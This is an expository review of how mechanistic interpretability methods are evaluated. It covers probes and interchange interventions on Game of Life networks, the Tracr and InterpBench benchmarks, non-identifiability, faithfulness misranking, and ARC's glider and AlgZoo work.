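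The cell's next state is a better target for a probe. No weighted sum of the nine input cells with a single cut-off can compute it, because a cell will be alive only if its number of live neighbours falls in a middle range. The first layer makes the next state easier to read, since B − 10A is above one half exactly when the cell will be alive.

Gray made this comparison for Rule 150. Four standard classifiers scored 0% on the held-out pattern when they received the raw neighbourhood. When they received the activity after the transformer layers instead, the random forest scored 94% to 100%. The other three varied from 0% to 100% between networks, so a researcher who tried only one of those might have missed the answer.

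An untrained network is a separate control, and its result depends on how flexible the probe is. A filter with random weights gives a different sum for almost every pattern, so whenever the filter is active, a lookup table could identify the pattern from the sum, and therefore the total. If the starting weights and biases are equally likely to be positive or negative, each filter is active for about half the patterns, and at least one of two filters is active for about three quarters. A flexible enough probe would score above 75% on half-full boards before any training. In networks as wide as Gilpin's, which distinguish all 512 patterns, it could score 100%.

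### Swaps that separate two explanations

Two accounts of the hand-set network fit its outputs. In the counting account, B carries the total number of live cells, and the later layers make the cell alive if the total is 3, or if it is 4 and the centre cell is alive. In the threshold account, B only indicates whether there are at least three live cells, and A indicates whether there are more than three live neighbours. The cell is alive if B is on and A is off.

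Setting B to 0 doesn't distinguish the accounts, because both correctly predict that every cell will be dead at the next step. The counting account predicts this because a B of 0 would mean a total of two or less. An interchange intervention is more informative. The researcher runs the network on two patterns and copies the activity of one part from the first run into the second.

For example, a dead cell with three live neighbours has A = 0 and B = 1. If B is replaced with 4, its value for a neighbourhood of six live cells, the counting account predicts a dead cell and the threshold account predicts a live one. The middle layer computes 4 − 0 = 4, so the cell is alive.

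There are 512 × 512 = 262,144 ways to choose the two patterns. Working through all of them gives:

| Prediction | Correct after copying B |
|---|---|
| Threshold account | 98.2% |
| Always dead | 68.7% |
| Counting account | 57.3% |

The counting account does worse than always predicting "dead", even though the probe supported it with a score of 98%.

The threshold account isn't exactly right either. It fails when a live cell with three live neighbours receives B from a neighbourhood with three live cells. A is then 0.1 instead of 0, because of the small weight on the centre cell, so the middle layer computes 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0 and the cell dies. This happens in 4,704 of the swaps, so a researcher who tried only a few well-chosen examples could easily miss it. The network actually compares B with 10A, and "two thresholds" is a very good approximation of that.

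The choice of replacement also matters. Suppose that the researcher wants to know how important A is and removes it:

| Replacement for A | Effect | Patterns still right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every cell with a total of at least 3 is alive | 186 of 512 |
| 1.23, the mean over all patterns | Every cell is dead | 372 of 512 |
| 0.006, the mean when a tenth of cells are alive | Same as with 0 | 186 of 512 |

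A value of 0 has the same effect on the next layer as an uncrowded neighbourhood, so it isn't neutral here. The mean over all patterns has the effect of a crowded neighbourhood, because 10 × 1.23 is greater than the maximum value of B.

Accuracy can also be misleading. Barez and colleagues define a part's necessity as the fraction of performance that the network loses without it. Setting B to 0 leaves 372 patterns right, so B's necessity is only 27%, even though the network now gives the same output for every input. Calculating accuracy separately for live and dead outcomes and averaging the two would make this failure clearer, because the average would fall to 50%, the same as guessing.

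### When several explanations pass

Swaps can rule out an explanation, but an explanation that passes them may not be the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues call this problem non-identifiability. For example, they found 85 working sub-networks in one small network for "exclusive or".

They also worked in the other direction on the same network, writing down two algorithms for exclusive or and then searching for groups of units whose activity could stand for each algorithm's intermediate steps. They counted a match only if swapping the activity always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so a perfect score on this test couldn't establish which algorithm the network used, or where.

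As the two hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with sub-networks, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of one sub-network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

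Some of this multiplicity may be real. If a wide network contains two complete copies of the Life circuit, each copy will work when the researcher deletes the other, so neither is necessary. Testing a sub-network in isolation can show that it computes the rule, but not that the full network relies on it.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation. They also consider the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it. By that standard, the threshold account of the Life network would be good enough for most purposes, provided the researcher also reports the swaps on which it fails.

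### Tracr and InterpBench

To measure how accurately an interpretability method identifies a network's mechanism, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they chose themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that produces such networks by turning short programs into transformer weights.

The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Tracr turns operations that change the value at each position separately into feedforward layers, and operations that collect values from selected positions into attention heads.

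One example program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. A feedforward layer marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. The compiled transformer uses 14 numbers per token, of which 12 represent the input, one holds the mark, and one holds the fraction. If a probe or a circuit-finding method locates the mark or the fraction anywhere else, the researcher knows that something is wrong.

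In a compiled transformer, however, each quantity has its own reserved place and most of the weights are zero. A method could do well on such transformers and badly on a trained network, where one unit may contribute to several quantities. To make more realistic test cases, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 transformers to use known circuits. They took 85 of the circuits from Tracr programs, and the other is a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2, which works out which person in a sentence receives something.

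Gupta and colleagues' training method uses swaps like those in the Life example. It assigns each step of the program to a part of the transformer, then makes the same swap in both and penalises the transformer if the outputs differ. In an earlier version of this method, the unassigned parts could still affect the output. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also swap the activity of those parts and penalise any change in the output.

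The different kinds of network provide different kinds of evidence:

| Network | Function known | Mechanism known | How the weights arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Life | Yes | No | Ordinary training |
| Hand-set for Life | Yes | Yes | A person chose them |
| Tracr | Yes | Yes | A compiler chose them |
| InterpBench | Yes | Largely | Training towards a chosen circuit |
| Language model | No | No | Ordinary training |

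InterpBench's mechanisms are largely but not fully known, because whether the unassigned parts of a network affect its output depends on the intervention. When Gupta and colleagues replaced these parts' activity with activity from another input or with its mean, the output changed little. When they used zeros, some of the parts did have an effect. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable.

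### How circuit-finding methods scored

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of the transformers. Each method ranks the connections in a network by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it, so the score reflects both false findings and missed connections.

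| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removes connections and measures the effect | Among the best |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates the effects from gradients at several points between two inputs | Not significantly different from ACDC |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections to keep | Close behind, but significantly worse than ACDC |
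| Subnetwork probing on whole parts | Learns which parts to keep | Clearly worse than ACDC |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates the effects from gradients at a single point | Poor |

Earlier comparisons showed no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, but they relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand. If people had missed some connections, a method that correctly found them would have received a lower score. This problem doesn't arise when the circuit is known in full.

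The benchmark may partly explain why some gradient-based methods did poorly. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their transformers were very small, possibly because they had trained the transformers to pass every swap. The same methods might do better in an ordinary transformer. With only 16 networks, the lack of a significant difference between the top two methods is weak evidence that they are equally good.

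Explaining a circuit requires finding it and then working out what each part does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests the second step separately by giving an AI agent the circuit and asking it to identify each part's role. The test uses 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 labelled parts. The correct answers come from the original programs, and the variety of tasks makes the agent less likely to answer by remembering a well-known circuit from the literature.

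### A good score for a worse circuit

Circuit-finding methods usually select circuits by faithfulness, or how well a circuit preserves the network's output when researchers replace all activity outside it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues reported that the worse of two circuits often gets the higher faithfulness score.

They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. The better circuit was the one that more often gave the same answer as the full network on 100 new prompts. They produced the candidates by swapping parts in and out of a reference circuit, so a poor search method couldn't be to blame. The reference circuits came from ten InterpBench transformers and from published studies of four language-model tasks. The share of pairs in which faithfulness favoured the worse circuit depended on what replaced the outside activity:

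| Replacement | InterpBench transformers | Language-model tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Activity from another prompt | 0.7% to 16.3% | 4.4% to 7.8% |
| Mean activity | 1.1% to 21.6% | 6.2% to 24.7% |
| Zeros | 8.4% to 70.2% | 18.6% to 53.4% |

Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit in one InterpBench transformer with edited versions of it. When ablated activations were replaced with zeros, the worse circuit received the higher faithfulness score in 71.7% of comparisons. In those cases, it matched the full network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the better circuit did.

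The same problem occurred with circuits that real search methods, ACDC and three others, found for the language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness, even when faithfulness was measured using activity from another prompt.

Geng and colleagues think the replacement is part of the cause. The parts inside the circuit receive inputs they would never get in the intact network, so a circuit can score well because it happens to tolerate those inputs. When they restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 misranked pairs came out in the right order. They had selected those 100 pairs, so the result shows that replacements can cause misranking, but not how often they do.

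Their definition of a better circuit also has limits. It is based on matching answers, and Méloux and colleagues showed that very different circuits can match them equally well. It also depends on replacing the activity outside the circuit, although always in the same way. The InterpBench transformers allow a stricter definition, because a researcher can count how many of the known connections each candidate contains.

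### Evaluation at the end of 2026

Standards for evaluating interpretability methods are still unsettled. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues report that researchers use incompatible measures, often choose favourable examples, and frequently leave out simple baselines. They propose evaluating every method in five ways:

- Do the importance scores match the effects of real interventions?
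- How much of the behaviour do the identified parts explain?
- Do the findings hold with different random seeds, settings and wordings?
- Are the parts necessary and sufficient, and do they affect this behaviour more than others?
- Does the explanation help people predict the network's behaviour or repair it?

They describe this as a starting point. The cut-offs for success have little theoretical basis, and running all the tests on a large model may take too much compute.

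Cellular automata take less compute to study, so a researcher can train hundreds of small networks on one rule. If an interpretability method gives different findings for different networks, it isn't necessarily unstable, because the networks may carry out the rule in different ways. The researcher should also run the method several times on the same network, where the right answer can't change.

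The test with people also needs adjusting, because anyone who knows Life can predict a correct network's output without an explanation of its mechanism. A fairer test would ask them to predict what happens after an intervention, such as copying B from one neighbourhood to another.

### Finding a glider

A rule table doesn't name every pattern that a person might care about. One example in Life is the glider, an arrangement of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. A researcher could therefore understand how a network applies the rule and still not know how to find a glider in the network's internal activity.

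The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, describes a thought experiment in *Finding gliders in the game of life*. Scientists who have never seen the grid and don't know the rule have two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its own cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%. The scientists suspect that something travels between the sensors, and they call it a glider.

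The scientists then train a model to predict the sensor readings. Suppose it does so by simulating a large grid of cells. The scientists want to find whatever in the model corresponds to a glider, so that they can tell real gliders from coincidences.

ARC suggests looking for an explanation of the correlation. Treating every cell as independent predicts no correlation. A better explanation is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance near the first sensor, and the glider then travels to the second without obstruction. A rough calculation on this basis predicts the pattern on 0.004% of steps, which is too low but 40 times the rate expected from coincidences. To classify a new case, the scientists check whether those events happened in the model's simulation, without having to recognise a glider themselves.

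The difficulty is choosing the right explanation. Other objects could also set off both sensors, so ARC would require the explanation to account for nearly all of the correlation in the training data. That requirement could make the explanation too narrow. If a new case contains a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, the gliders are real, but the explanation may not cover them because they didn't form by chance. ARC proposes looking for the latest event that caused both sensors to fire, which would be the moving glider rather than the way it formed, but isn't sure this will work.

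ARC is ultimately concerned with AI systems that predict what people will observe. It wants to distinguish cases where people are safe from cases where someone has tampered with the sensors to make them look safe.

The thought experiment also assumes that the model contains a grid. A trained model might instead learn only that the second sensor often fires 100 steps after the first. It would then have no representation of gliders for the scientists to find.

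A researcher could test this idea in Life by running the grid, recording when a glider actually crossed both sensors, and training a model on the sensor readings alone. They could then count how many gliders a proposed detector misses and how many coincidences it mistakes for gliders, keeping glider guns for the final test.

### Whether the results carry over to language models

A method that succeeds in these tests could still fail on a language model. In Life, a cell's next state depends on nine cells, there is no noise, and every pattern has one right answer. Each InterpBench transformer carries out a single small algorithm. A language model uses the same parts to do a huge number of things, and some interpretability methods exist specifically to separate them out. Gupta and colleagues didn't evaluate one such method, the sparse autoencoder, because their transformers represent too few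 quantities for a meaningful test.

Gupta and colleagues reply that failing such a test is informative even if passing it isn't, because a method that can't find the right circuit in a tiny transformer trained on one task won't give faithful results in a large language model.

This is persuasive only if larger models share the cause of the failure. They may not have the very small gradients found in InterpBench. But the cause of the misleading probe result in the Life network isn't specific to Life. Any layer can discard a distinction that its task doesn't need, and a probe will still score well if the test data rarely contain the cases that would reveal this. The problem with replacing activity by zeros isn't limited to InterpBench either, since Geng and colleagues also found it in language models.

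It is less clear whether non-identifiability carries over to language models. Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more explanations and that networks trained on several tasks had fewer. Language models are larger and perform more tasks, so the first trend suggests they would have more explanations and the second suggests fewer. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

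ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on simple tasks, gives another reason to begin with small networks. ARC judges how well a researcher understands a network by whether they can calculate its accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by running it on random examples. For a 10-parameter network that compares two numbers, the calculation gave an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

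The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. A larger network, with 432 parameters, finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out approximately what five of that network's 16 hidden units compute, but most of the others are more densely connected, and ARC couldn't calculate the network's accuracy well enough. It expects that networks of this size will need to be easy for researchers to understand before they can fully understand a language model. But many useful methods have more modest aims, such as detecting one kind of behaviour, and might work without a full understanding.

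A single step of Life is too easy for ARC's standard, because checking all 512 possible neighborhoods gives the exact accuracy with very little computation. But researchers can make the task harder in stages by adding noise with stochastic rules, increasing the number of states, or training one transformer on thousands of rules so that its parts have to serve many purposes. They would still know the rule at every stage. If a method worked on Life but failed when only noise was added, they would know to look for the cause in the noise.
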